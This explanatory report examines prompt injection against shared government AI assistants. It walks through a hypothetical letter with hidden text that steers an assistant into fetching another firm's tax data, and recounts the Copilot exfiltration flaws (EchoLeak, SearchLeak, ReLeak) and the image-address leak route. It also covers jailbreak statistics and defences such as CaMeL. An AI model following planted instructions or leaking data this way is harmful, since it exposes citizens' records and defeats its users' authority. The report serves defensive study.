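Engineers partly defend against hidden instructions by training models to rank the operator's instructions above anything in a document that looks like an instruction, marking outside text as data, and running detectors that search for attacks. David C thinks some of these defences are worth using, and cites Microsoft's finding that marking the data makes injection harder. But he argues that each one tries to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that doesn't have one. He is wary of lists of forbidden phrases because an attacker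 can always reword an instruction. He thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed the way parameterised queries fixed SQL injection.

A shared assistant puts the same model in many offices, and wording that fools the model in one office will often fool it in the next. Forged letters fool human clerks too, but they are easier to contain, because a forger has to fool clerks one at a time and a clerk who becomes suspicious can warn the rest.

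David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security engineering, a confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the person making a request and is tricked into using those rights for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but in his view a model stays confusable, so builders should assume that an attacker may one day use every tool they give it. He recommends reducing a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Designs that follow this rule can contain an attack even when it tricks the model.

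The history of SQL injection is also relevant to governments now connecting their agencies. Those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used SQL and few of their owners had protected them. Better defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C fears the same will happen with prompt injection if organisations build language models into most of their software before they consider the risk.

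### The user and the third party

In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the chat. Many such attempts are jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make the assistant break its own rules. GDS has counted 508 jailbreak attempts against GOV.UK Chat. The damage is often modest. *AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-IE) wrote for public bodies, describes how a Stanford student got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions. A direct attacker uses his own login, if he logs in at all, and the reply comes back to him. He gains significant access only if the assistant's credential can reach more than his own can.

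In an indirect injection, a third party plants the instruction in something the assistant will read later, such as a web page, a form, an email or a file. The attacker needs no account and may never use the system directly. The assistant acts with the rights of its innocent user. The attack is also easy to repeat. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which compromises every vulnerable assistant that summarises it.

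Public bodies are unusually open to this kind of attack. A company can discard messages from people it doesn't know, but a benefits office has to read the claims, complaints and medical letters that strangers send it, and many agencies have a legal duty to consider whatever arrives. Almost every useful task for an assistant in such an office starts with a document that someone outside government wrote.

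### One letter, two agencies

In a hypothetical case, a grants office (agency A) takes applications from small firms, and a tax agency (agency B) holds the accounts of every firm in the country. The two agencies share an assistant, and the tax agency has given it a tool for looking up a firm's record. Officials at the grants office use the assistant to confirm an applicant's turnover without phoning the tax agency.

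Someone applies for a grant and attaches a supporting letter. One paragraph, in type too small and pale for a person to notice, instructs whatever software processes the file to include a competitor's tax figures in its reply. Nothing happens when the letter arrives, because at this point the grants office only stores the file.

Two days later an official asks the assistant to summarise the application and draft an acknowledgement. Because the assistant is connected to the office's incoming documents, the full text of the letter enters the model's input along with the official's request. If the official had read the letter on paper, the hidden paragraph would have had no effect.

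A good model will usually ignore the hidden instruction. If it doesn't, it can carry out the request using the tool that connects it to agency B, the tax agency. Without that tool, the model could have spoiled the draft, but it could not have fetched anybody's accounts.

The tax agency's system then checks the credential, which is genuine, and officials at the grants office are entitled to look up firms. The applicant may see only his own firm's record, but the system has no sign that the request began with him, so it returns the competitor's figures and logs a routine query from a partner agency. Najyb Al Maskari, who runs government cybersecurity operations for Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement, regards this as the main danger. He says in Khaleej Times' *AI agents could be tricked into accessing sensitive UAE government data* (2026) that attackers will give an agent tasks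 and it will carry them out "as if they were authorised".

The attacker still has to receive the figures. The grants office is sending the applicant an acknowledgement anyway, so it will post the accounts to the attacker if the official signs the letter without reading to the end, or if the assistant is allowed to send routine letters itself. Builders can easily overlook this route because a reply to an applicant does not look like a way of exporting data. An attacker who wants to change a record does not need this route. If the tool could also update the bank account that receives a firm's refunds, the attacker could use the hidden paragraph to request that change, and the acknowledgement could be ordinary.

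NCSC-IE describes similar consequences in a scenario where a criminal takes over the AI agents that handle tax filings, issues false refunds at scale and extracts taxpayers' data through the agents' connections. The criminal gets in through a flaw in the agent platform rather than a planted document, but NCSC-IE warns in the same assessment that prompt injection can help an attacker carry out commands in connected systems and move from one to the next. It also found that few of the Irish public bodies it surveyed monitor their AI systems specifically, so a query like the one in the invented case might go unnoticed in the tax agency's log for a long time.

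### The same letter in four kinds of assistant

This attack would fail early against an assistant that answers only from public pages. GOV.UK Chat and the current version of America.gov don't accept letters for officials and have no tools for opening records. The worst outcome is a bad answer, which can still harm the person who relies on it.

In a network of chatbots such as Estonia's Bürokratt, the instruction could travel inside a message that one agency's system sends to another's. The message would appear to be a partner's request, so if the receiving agency trusts partners more than outsiders, it would trust the attacker's instruction more than if the attacker had sent it directly. An attacker could do little harm while the network mostly gives out information, but the plan includes payments and contracts, which users would confirm. A confirmation protects the user only if the receiving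 system itself displays what it is about to do. If the model writes the summary on the confirmation screen, an attacker who controls the model also controls the summary.

Staff platforms come closest to the invented case, because officials have wide access and spend much of their day working with documents from outside. South Korean officials already use Solar Pro 4 to draft replies to complaints. Their closed network makes it hard for a planted instruction to send data to a foreign server, but replies to complainants are meant to leave that network. The risk to a second agency depends on what its staff have connected to the platform through the API. Japan's Gennai agent can share minutes with colleagues by itself, so a planted instruction there might at first spread only within one department.

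America.gov is meant to become a single entry point for transactions, where the assistant would act for a signed-in citizen. A planted instruction could then reach many agencies, but only that citizen's file at each, provided the assistant's credential is as narrow as the citizen's own rights. The attacker would also have to get the instruction to the citizen's assistant, perhaps in a downloaded form or a certificate from a dishonest intermediary. One launch demonstration sent a marriage certificate to several agencies at once. If those agencies used AI to read incoming documents, a doctored certificate would give the attacker a separate chance at each agency.

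### Polluted source pages

America.gov reads roughly 29,000 government websites rather than letters from strangers, and it picks up changes to those sites at once. Someone who broke into one neglected agency site might therefore change what America.gov tells the public. This is an inference from how officials have described the design, and FedScoop did not report any such attack.

An attacker could also do harm without tricking the model. Suppose he replaces the telephone number on a page about disability benefits with his own. The assistant retrieves the page and repeats the number accurately, and callers give him their Social Security numbers. Training a model to resist hidden instructions doesn't prevent this, because the page contains none. A hidden instruction could do more, such as adding the attacker's link to an answer that draws mainly on other agencies' pages, but only if the model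 followed it.

Retrieval limits the reach of a tampered page. The software looks for passages close in meaning to the question, so a tampered page about fishing permits should come up mostly when people ask about fishing. An attacker could avoid this limit by adding a false page about passports to the fishing agency's site. Some people might see that page if America.gov selects passages by closeness of meaning alone, but nobody would if it gives priority to the State Department's own pages for passport questions.

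Immediate updates also help defenders, because a repaired page takes effect as quickly as a damaged one. However, America.gov stores replies for two hours, so people who ask exactly the same question could keep receiving the false answer for a while after the agency corrects its page.

An attacker could plant some hidden instructions without breaking into an agency's systems. American agencies publish comments from the public on proposed rules, along with attached files, and any of these could contain instructions meant for an AI assistant. GDS lowers this risk for GOV.UK Chat by leaving out whole categories of document and drawing on a single publishing system. For an assistant that draws on 29,000 sites, somebody would have to decide what to leave out of each one, or set a general rule that excludes outsiders' text everywhere.

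### The Copilot leaks

The best-documented attacks of this kind are on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into the office software that many public bodies use. Copilot reads a user's email, files and chats, so it connects stores of data within one organisation. None of the known attacks crossed from one public body to another, but they show that a stranger can place text in one store to make Copilot take data from the others, as in the invented letter.

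Researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that they named EchoLeak. They reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft finished the fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email with hidden instructions, which the employee did not have to open. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant, the instructions took effect, and Copilot could send out whatever was in its working context. Aim Labs called this the first "zero-click" flaw in an AI product, meaning the victim does not have to do anything with the attacker's message.

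SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said that nobody had used it in a real attack and that customers did not need to do anything. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2025) that his team had needed about three months to work out how Copilot worked internally. An outsider attacking a closed commercial product may need a similar amount of effort, at least as of early 2025.

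Two more disclosures followed in 2026. SC Media's *SearchLeak vulnerability allows data theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise* describes one of them, an attack called SearchLeak that researchers at the security firm Varonis built against Copilot's enterprise version. The victim had to click a link, which carried the instruction into Copilot as though the victim had typed it. Copilot then searched the victim's mailbox or stored files and put what it found into the address of an image. When Microsoft's search engine, Bing, requested the image from the attacker's server, the request delivered the data. Microsoft has fixed the flaw. SearchLeak is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection, because the attacker wrote the instruction but it arrived where the user's own words go.

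On 3 December 2026 the team that had found EchoLeak, now at Cato Networks, published three more zero-click attacks under the name ReLeak. They had used AI agents to write and test malicious messages. In each attack, an email led Copilot to collect data that the victim could see, including other emails, documents and financial information, and send it out. One attack again used an image address that Bing fetched, another used a link inside a document that Copilot generated, and the third used Copilot's tool for running code, which got past the limits on its network access. Microsoft fixed the flaws on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

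Cato knew of no affected customers, but a victim of such an attack would have had nothing to notice. Microsoft had built protections specifically against injected instructions, and ReLeak got past them. Both ReLeak and EchoLeak worked because Copilot did not reliably separate untrusted content from legitimate instructions. About eighteen months after the first fix, the same researchers could still exploit that fault through new exits, as one would expect from David C's argument.

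### How often the attacks succeed

In one large public test, the security company Gray Swan ran a competition with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer screen. In each scenario, participants could insert text at a set place in something the agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and had to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In nearly all scenarios, an attempt succeeded only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of what had happened.

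Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting every practice attempt. Participants submitted 67,634 attacks for judging after seeing how the model responded, and about one in eight of those succeeded. Some methods worked on 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several developers, so using models from two suppliers, as America.gov does, may do little to protect a shared assistant.

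Unlike a real attacker, competitors could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to discover which tools an assistant had. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their figures an upper bound on what a single exchange can achieve, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. The competitors' advantage is smaller against a public assistant, because anyone can open it and practise, and smaller still when the government has published how the system works.

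The newest detailed figures come from Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026. Fable 5.2 followed in November. Gray Swan picked 1,804 attacks that had worked across several models and ran them in 37 scenarios. Anthropic reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. It leaves out models that recent competitors had targeted, since those tend to do worse.

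| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest rival | – | – | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | – | – | 24% to 53% |

The developer with the best scores published this comparison, and the test conditions were not quite equal. Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special defences against injection, but a filter sent 23% of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model. Rival models ran as their makers offer them to the public, with or without extra safeguards. Even so, those differences don't easily explain a range as wide as 1% to 53%.

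Testing with a fixed list of attacks also makes a model look more resistant than it is, as Anthropic acknowledges. Its staff ran a harder test with Shade, a Gray Swan program that learns to attack by practising. Shade trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then made 200 attempts at each scenario against the new ones. Against Fable 5.1, it succeeded in 9.26% of attempts and at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios. With Anthropic's injection detectors switched on, those figures fell to 2.05% of attempts and 18 scenarios. Without detectors, Shade succeeded against the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5 in only 0.3% of attempts and seven scenarios, so a government that buys the most capable model may not get the most resistant one.

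How often attacks succeed depends heavily on the setting. On the fixed list, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in 4.1% of cases when it operated a computer screen, in 0.3% when it wrote code and in none when it called tools. VentureBeat reported in February 2026 that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, never succeeded in one restricted coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model worked through a screen. With 200 attempts, the reported success rate on screen was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Many older government systems have no API for an assistant to call. If builders get round this by letting the assistant click through the old website as a person would, it will be working in the setting where models are most vulnerable to these attacks.

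OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the malicious text comes from the user, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). OpenAI's own attacking program wrote those attacks. When the malicious text arrived in outside content, attacks on Sol succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, and the rates for the two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, were 3.32% and 2.94%. The two tests used different attacks, so their rates are only roughly comparable, but a check that covers only what users type into the chat would miss most of the problem.

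A new model version is not always better than the last at blocking prompt injection. Norwegian researchers found in Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at this, and objected that Anthropic had reported the decline quietly under a reassuring headline. They saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. Fable 5.1 has since reversed the decline on the fixed list. A government whose supplier replaces the model every few months is exposed to both declines and improvements.

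Even at the best rate, the risk grows with the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Gray Swan recorded five successes in 7,124 runs against Fable 5.1, a rate of 0.07%. At that rate, the formula gives the 1.0% in the table for 15 attempts and about 50% for 1,000. The second figure is an extrapolation from only five successes, and a real office might notice a thousand strange letters. But Dziemian and colleagues found that successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout their competition, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas, and a national benefits agency receives far more than a thousand documents a day.

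None of these tests involved a government assistant, and their results are of little use for judging a particular one unless its operator names the exact model. Gebbia named the two models behind America.gov but not their versions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists six rounds of the Gray Swan competition up to August 2026 and describes a new three-week contest with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them, with their surrounding software in place.

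## Limiting what the assistant is allowed to do

Supporters of connecting agencies under restrictions want the assistant's powers to be so narrow that an attacker gains little by getting the model to follow a malicious instruction. A government that rents its model from a supplier has few other options, because it can't retrain the model. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) says that teams in that position "cannot change what the model believes, only what it is permitted to do".

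### An assistant with too much authority

In March 2026, Meta launched an AI support assistant that, among other things, helped people who were locked out of their Instagram accounts. Users could ask it to email them a password reset link. Attackers found that they could name someone else's account and have the link sent to their own email address, because the software behind the assistant did not compare that address with the one on file. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that on the last weekend of May, intruders briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member with pro-Iranian images.

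Meta put the number of accounts at 20,225. This is an upper bound, according to SecurityWeek, because some people who reset their passwords through the tool may have been the real owners. The attackers could not log in to accounts that had two-factor authentication turned on, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone.

In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company's lawyer Amber Hannah wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. That is probably accurate, and it makes the case more useful to governments. The assistant could start a reset on anyone's account, so the attackers only had to ask for one, without hiding an instruction or tricking the model. If the assistant had held only the rights of the person typing, it could not have started the reset, because a stranger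 who hasn't logged in has no rights over an account.

Account recovery is hard to fit under this rule because the people who need it can't log in. A government login service faces the same problem whenever a citizen loses a phone. Ordinary software therefore has to check the email address and reject any mismatch, however the request is worded.

### Narrowing its powers

If an assistant can only read public pages, as with GOV.UK Chat and the current America.gov, an attacker can do little except feed it a false page. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) includes a table of threats and controls, which pairs instructions hidden in retrieved text with restrictions on sources and a list of the tools each task may use. A read-only assistant can't deliver most of what governments have promised, however, because citizens would still fill in every form themselves.

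Before an assistant can open personal records, its builders have to decide whose access rights it will use. The easy choice is a service account, a login that belongs to the program and often opens every file in the system, so an attacker who steers the assistant can reach everyone's records. If the assistant instead acts with the rights of the signed-in user, an attacker who plants an instruction can reach only that user's file at each agency. Every agency must then be able to receive and verify the user's identity, which many older systems weren't built to do.

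Limiting an assistant to its user's rights gives much less protection on staff platforms. In the invented case of the grants office, the official was allowed to look up any firm in the country, so an assistant with the official's rights could still fetch the competitor's accounts. David C's stricter rule, which cuts the assistant's rights to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading, would have prevented this. It would also have stopped the official from using the assistant to check the applicant's turnover while the letter was open, unless the tax agency let the applicant's rights cover that one lookup.

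Builders can also grant a separate permission for each action. Somebody has to work out in advance which permissions each task needs, and a task fails if any are missing. Li, Wen and colleagues tested this approach in *AgentDyn* (2026), a set of 60 open-ended tasks in shopping, software management and daily life. Three commercial models completed 52% to 60% of the tasks with no defence. With Progent, a system that sets and updates permissions for each tool as the agent works, the same models completed 7% to 25%. Progent struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and its mistakes accumulated until it had blocked almost everything useful.

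Permission to use a whole tool can also be too broad. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent may send email, an attacker can still get sensitive data out in a plausible-looking message. A useful permission for the grants office would therefore specify the recipient and the kind of information the message may contain.

Human confirmation is a natural safeguard for payments and changes of bank details. Ordinary software must write the confirmation screen, but a person still has to read it, and an official who approves fifty correct requests a day will probably stop reading them closely. Asking before every step would also defeat the purpose of an agent. Li and colleagues found that agents often stopped after asking the user for confirmation, so they instructed the agents to finish every task without asking. Their results therefore exclude any protection an attentive person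 would have given.

The most demanding limit is never to combine private data, untrusted text and the power to act in one session. An attacker who plants an instruction needs the assistant to read it, have access to something worth stealing, and be able to send that out or change a record. The grants office gave its assistant all three abilities at once, and removing any one of them would have stopped the theft. But a benefits office can hardly give up any of them, because it has to read a claimant's letter, check the claimant's file and change a payment.

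Such an office could split the work between two sessions. One would read the letter and fill in fixed fields, such as a date and an amount, and the other would act on those fields without seeing the letter. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes a looser version, in which one agent reads outside text and passes short hints to a second agent that can act. A detector screens each hint. The paper calls this secure by design, but unlike a field that accepts only a date, the design relies on the assumption that an attacker will find it hard to write a short hint that gets past the detector and fools the second agent.

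Software can apply the same idea with labels. The simplest design in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) labels the whole conversation as untrusted or confidential once a tool returns any such text, then blocks the agent from using certain tools. The paper's more refined design, FIDES, keeps such text out of the model's context when including it would make the label more restrictive, so the agent can still use more of its tools.

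Labels of this kind can greatly reduce the number of ordinary tasks an agent completes. *SPA* (2026) tested an agent with and without them. Attackers succeeded four times in 949 runs without the labels and never with them, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 53% to 29%. The labels mostly blocked it from putting outside text into a more trusted tool, which is roughly what processing a claim requires.

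### CaMeL, step by step

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) lets an agent use untrusted text without letting that text choose the agent's actions. It builds on Simon Willison's 2023 idea of dividing the work between two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues explain the mechanism in *CaMeLoT* (2026), and it is easiest to follow in the grants office example.

The official asks the assistant to summarise the application, look up the applicant's turnover and draft an acknowledgement. A "privileged" model receives this request and descriptions of the tools, but not the application. It then writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the file, summarises it, extracts the firm's registration number, looks up that number at the tax agency and saves a draft acknowledgement.

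Ordinary software called an interpreter then runs the program. When a step requires reading the application, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The hidden paragraph may well mislead that model, but the model can only return a value, such as a bad summary or a wrong number, which the interpreter stores without showing it to the privileged model. The program has no step that fetches the competitor's accounts requested in the hidden paragraph, and nobody can add one now.

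An applicant could instead leave out the instruction and write the competitor's registration number where his own should be. The program would then look up the wrong firm in a step that the official did want. CaMeL deals with this by attaching to every value a record of where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against policies that the agency has written. The applicant would not be among the permitted readers of the competitor's accounts, so a policy on outgoing letters would block the program from sending them to him.

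CaMeL has two remaining weaknesses. It cannot stop a letter from containing false claims, and the official may still read a misleading summary. An attacker can also influence any choice the program leaves open. If the privileged model writes a step that marks applications mentioning a deadline as urgent, any applicant can have theirs marked urgent by mentioning one, just as they could with a human clerk.

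### How much usefulness CaMeL costs

On AgentDojo, the most widely used set of tests for these attacks, CaMeL stopped almost all of them and left the agents fairly useful. Li and colleagues argue that AgentDojo overstates how well CaMeL works, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. All of their own tasks require this, and many also include a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a website's request to log in first. A defence that ignores every outside instruction will fail on those.

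| Defence | How it works | GPT-4o: tasks completed | GPT-4o: attacks that succeeded | Claude Sonnet 3.5: tasks completed | Claude Sonnet 3.5: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% | 60.0% | 11.9% |
| Spotlighting | Marks outside text as data | 55.0% | 27.6% | 58.3% | 3.8% |
| ProtectAI | Filters text that looks like an attack | 0.0% | 0.9% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Progent | Sets permissions for each tool | 6.7% | 1.7% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
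| DRIFT | Plans at the start, then checks later changes | 30.0% | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.1% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the models tested. Li and colleagues chose old models because their makers had probably not trained them on this well-known attack. Better models may write better programs, but a program written before the agent has seen anything still can't include an unforeseeable step.

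CaMeL reduces performance less when newer models do more predictable work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested five models on industrial maintenance tasks in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. In some, a helper agent could not find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued because it had no step to check for the difference.

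Some government tasks, such as renewing a passport or reporting a change of address, follow steps that the agency has already fixed, so a program written in advance should suit them. Other tasks are less predictable. An official who opens a complaint about three overlapping benefits doesn't know what to look up until he has read it. Narrow powers therefore look more practical for citizens' transactions than for the staff platforms, where the assistant reads far more text from outsiders.

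### When protected assistants call each other

The same study is directly relevant to connecting agencies. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One agent took the user's request, another could query a database, and a third could send messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague named Julie on Slack, an office chat service. The database contained a planted instruction to send the applicants' details to an outside email address as well.

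The database agent and the coordinating agent both followed their programs. The coordinating agent put the summary into a sentence asking the third agent to send it to Julie. The third agent treated that sentence as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction in it as a genuine order and added a step that emailed the data out. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering", because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another.

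They also prove that this problem arises in any system where one agent calls another and at least one of them has a tool that returns outside text. The proof assumes that a user can ask an agent for a tool's result and can ask it to use one tool's result in calling the next. If the agent that reads the outside text can call another agent, some request will make it pass the text on as part of an instruction. If it can only be called, its caller can receive the text and send it back in a second call. Either way, outside text helps determine what some agent does, even if every agent is secure by itself.

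So a government could test each agency's chatbot, find each one secure, and still have an unsafe network. To address this, Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two separate channels. One carries instructions, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The other carries data with a record of its origin, and the receiving agent's privileged model never reads the contents. This added only 3.2 points to the average loss of usefulness.

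Peters-Gill and colleagues tested each model with 949 attack cases. The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% when each agent had CaMeL separately, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. Much of the drop came from two older models. Attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against an unprotected GPT-4.1 and never against an unprotected GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute the GPT-5.5 result partly to weak attacks in the test. They ran all their tests without policies on data, so the tests did not cover the trick with the wrong registration number.

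Published defences have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt than in fixed tests, although limits on what an agent may do have held up better than filters, as Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026). They also found that attacks succeed far more often when the user names no action and leaves the agent to do whatever a document asks. A government form on which citizens specify exactly what they want is safer in this respect than an open chat box.

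The safety proof does not yet cover a network like Bürokratt, because it assumes agents arranged in a tree, where each has a single caller, while agencies' chatbots may pass users to each other in any direction. The current interpreter can also lose track of a value's origin when an untrusted condition influences it indirectly. Every agency would also have to use the same two channels and respect the others' labels, so a single agency with an ordinary chatbot would make the network vulnerable again.

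### Other designs from 2026

CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, adds a check on the whole program before any of it runs. CaMeL's own policies apply to one tool call at a time, so an agent could work for an hour before discovering that it lacks an approval. CaMeLoT maps every path the program could take and tests that map against rules, using a standard tool called a model checker. In the paper's example, a security team must approve before an agent cuts a computer off from the network. If a path breaks the rule, the checker produces that path, and the privileged model gets a description of it and tries again.

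A benefits agency could similarly require every path to a payment to include a confirmation step. CaMeLoT treats a loop as if it might run any number of times, so it sometimes rejects a safe program. It also checks only that the confirmation step is present, not whether the person confirming pays attention.

Another successor is for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Models resist these attacks worst in this setting, and agents will likely have to work this way with old systems that have no API. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), the privileged model writes its whole plan, with branches for what it might meet, before any model processes a screenshot. A quarantined model then examines the screenshots, and a separate check can abort the task if it detects an attack. A misleading page might still make the agent follow the wrong branch of the plan.

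### Estonia's agent codes

Users of Estonia's digital services already let AI agents act with their authority. One e-resident (a foreigner with an Estonian digital identity) has described using Claude to deal with the tax board and manage his bank accounts, entering codes himself only now and then. On 16 June 2026 Prime Minister Kristen Michal approved a proposal from his AI advisory council to make Estonia the first country to give AI agents identity codes. *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (ERR News, 2026) reported that people would no longer have to hand an assistant all their rights. People across the country could instead give permission for each action, allowing an assistant only to view data, prepare a document, draw up a payment or spend up to a set amount.

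Critics thought "identity" was the wrong word. The lawyer Peeter P. Mõtsküla argued in *Tehisaruagendid vajavad kaelarihmu, mitte passe* ("AI agents need collars, not passports") that an agent needs a mark showing who owns it and answers for it, and narrow powers that the owner can withdraw. He agreed with the government's aim of limited, revocable authority, and pointed out that engineers already have tools for it, such as tokens that carry restricted rights. Meelis Kull, a professor of AI at the University of Tartu, thought codes were sensible because they could show whom an agent works for, but added that giving an agent an identity would not prevent mistakes.

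By September the government had retreated. Anni Lehari, who leads Aruait, a €1 million state project on AI agents, said agents would not get personal codes and that the person would remain responsible for what an agent does. ERR News' *AI agents will not get Estonian ID codes* reports that the state is trying to bring 800 direct public services under one set of principles. Lehari said the state has neither an overview of these services nor a secure way to let AI operate in them. Aruait runs until the end of 2028.

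The bill that followed in the autumn is narrower still. A person could register one agent and receive an extra "agent code", which a central database would link to that person. Registration would be voluntary. Companies could not register agents at first, although the original plan included them and allowed several agents each. Liina Vahtras, the minister of economic affairs and industry, says the code would let people distinguish between themselves and the machine acting for them.

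Cybernetica, a company that helped to build Estonia's digital state, sent in 11 pages of criticism and called the bill dangerous in its present form. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, explained why in an interview with the public broadcaster ERR (*Cybernetica arendusjuht*). If someone gives an agent their ID card and PIN codes, the agent gets all of that person's rights. If the state created a second account with fewer rights but the same card opened both, the agent could choose the fuller account, and Ansper expects that sooner or later it would. So each reduced set of rights needs its own means of logging in, as strong as the ID card. If that login were weaker and people gave it their full authority, the whole system would become less secure.

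Registration alone does not provide such a login, and nobody has designed one yet. Ansper adds that registration may be unnecessary, because each organisation could issue restricted accounts itself and the protocols for the planned European digital identity wallet may provide whatever else is needed. His objection is persuasive on the technical point. The June proposal was valuable because it would limit what an agent could do, while the bill would create a list of agents before anyone knows how to enforce those limits.

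Vahtras replies that legal and technical work are proceeding in parallel, and that if the technical group fails, the amended law will have harmed no one. The IT industry association thinks the bill does not yet make clear that the person stays responsible, and wants it to do so. According to Kivipuur's opinion piece against the plan, *Kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, the Competition Authority objected that nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of the codes.

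Only the Government Office, and no ministry, approved the draft by the deadline. Vahtras still intended to revise it when ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* appeared. The government hoped to send it to the Riigikogu, the Estonian parliament, by early November and to change the law by the end of the year.

### Abu Dhabi's monitoring and shut-off controls

Abu Dhabi is focusing on what agents do once they are running. Its Department of Government Enablement is placing more than 50 government entities under common protections, including monitoring, auditing, limits on what models may do and the ability to shut a model down if it misbehaves. Najyb Al Maskari told Khaleej Times in October 2026 that none of these is enough on its own. He sees serious trouble when organisations build agents and leave them to run unobserved.

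A department that watches 50 entities can notice the same strange request at several of them. But Al Maskari worries most about actions that look authorised, and those will look normal to a monitor too.

Meta's experience suggests that detecting a problem takes longer than switching off the tool. Meta switched off the Instagram tool on 31 May, the day it discovered the problem. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) noted that the company's filing in Maine dates the incident to 17 April, so the attackers may have had more than six weeks. Al Maskari gave no figures for how quickly his department would notice a misbehaving agent. Shutting down a model that many entities share would interrupt all of them, so officials may hesitate to do it on suspicion alone unless they can cut off one tool or one agency at a time.

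## Shared credentials, platforms and contractors

Limits on what an assistant may do only help if an attacker has to go through the assistant. An attacker who steals the assistant's credentials can access the agencies' databases directly. A flaw in the assistant's platform may expose many customers at once, and a supplier may be easier to break into than the government. These attacks don't require tricking the language model, so they could work even if the model resisted every prompt injection.

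### What a token is

The best-documented case began with Drift, a chat assistant that companies put on their websites. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, used it to let any visitor contact the company. Many companies connected Drift to Salesforce, an online service where they keep customer records and support requests.

To connect Drift to Salesforce, an administrator logs in to Salesforce and approves Drift. Salesforce then gives Drift a token, a long string of characters that Drift sends with each request for data. This method follows a standard called OAuth, which gives a program access without sharing anyone's password. An access token usually expires quickly, but a refresh token lasts longer and lets the program get new ones.

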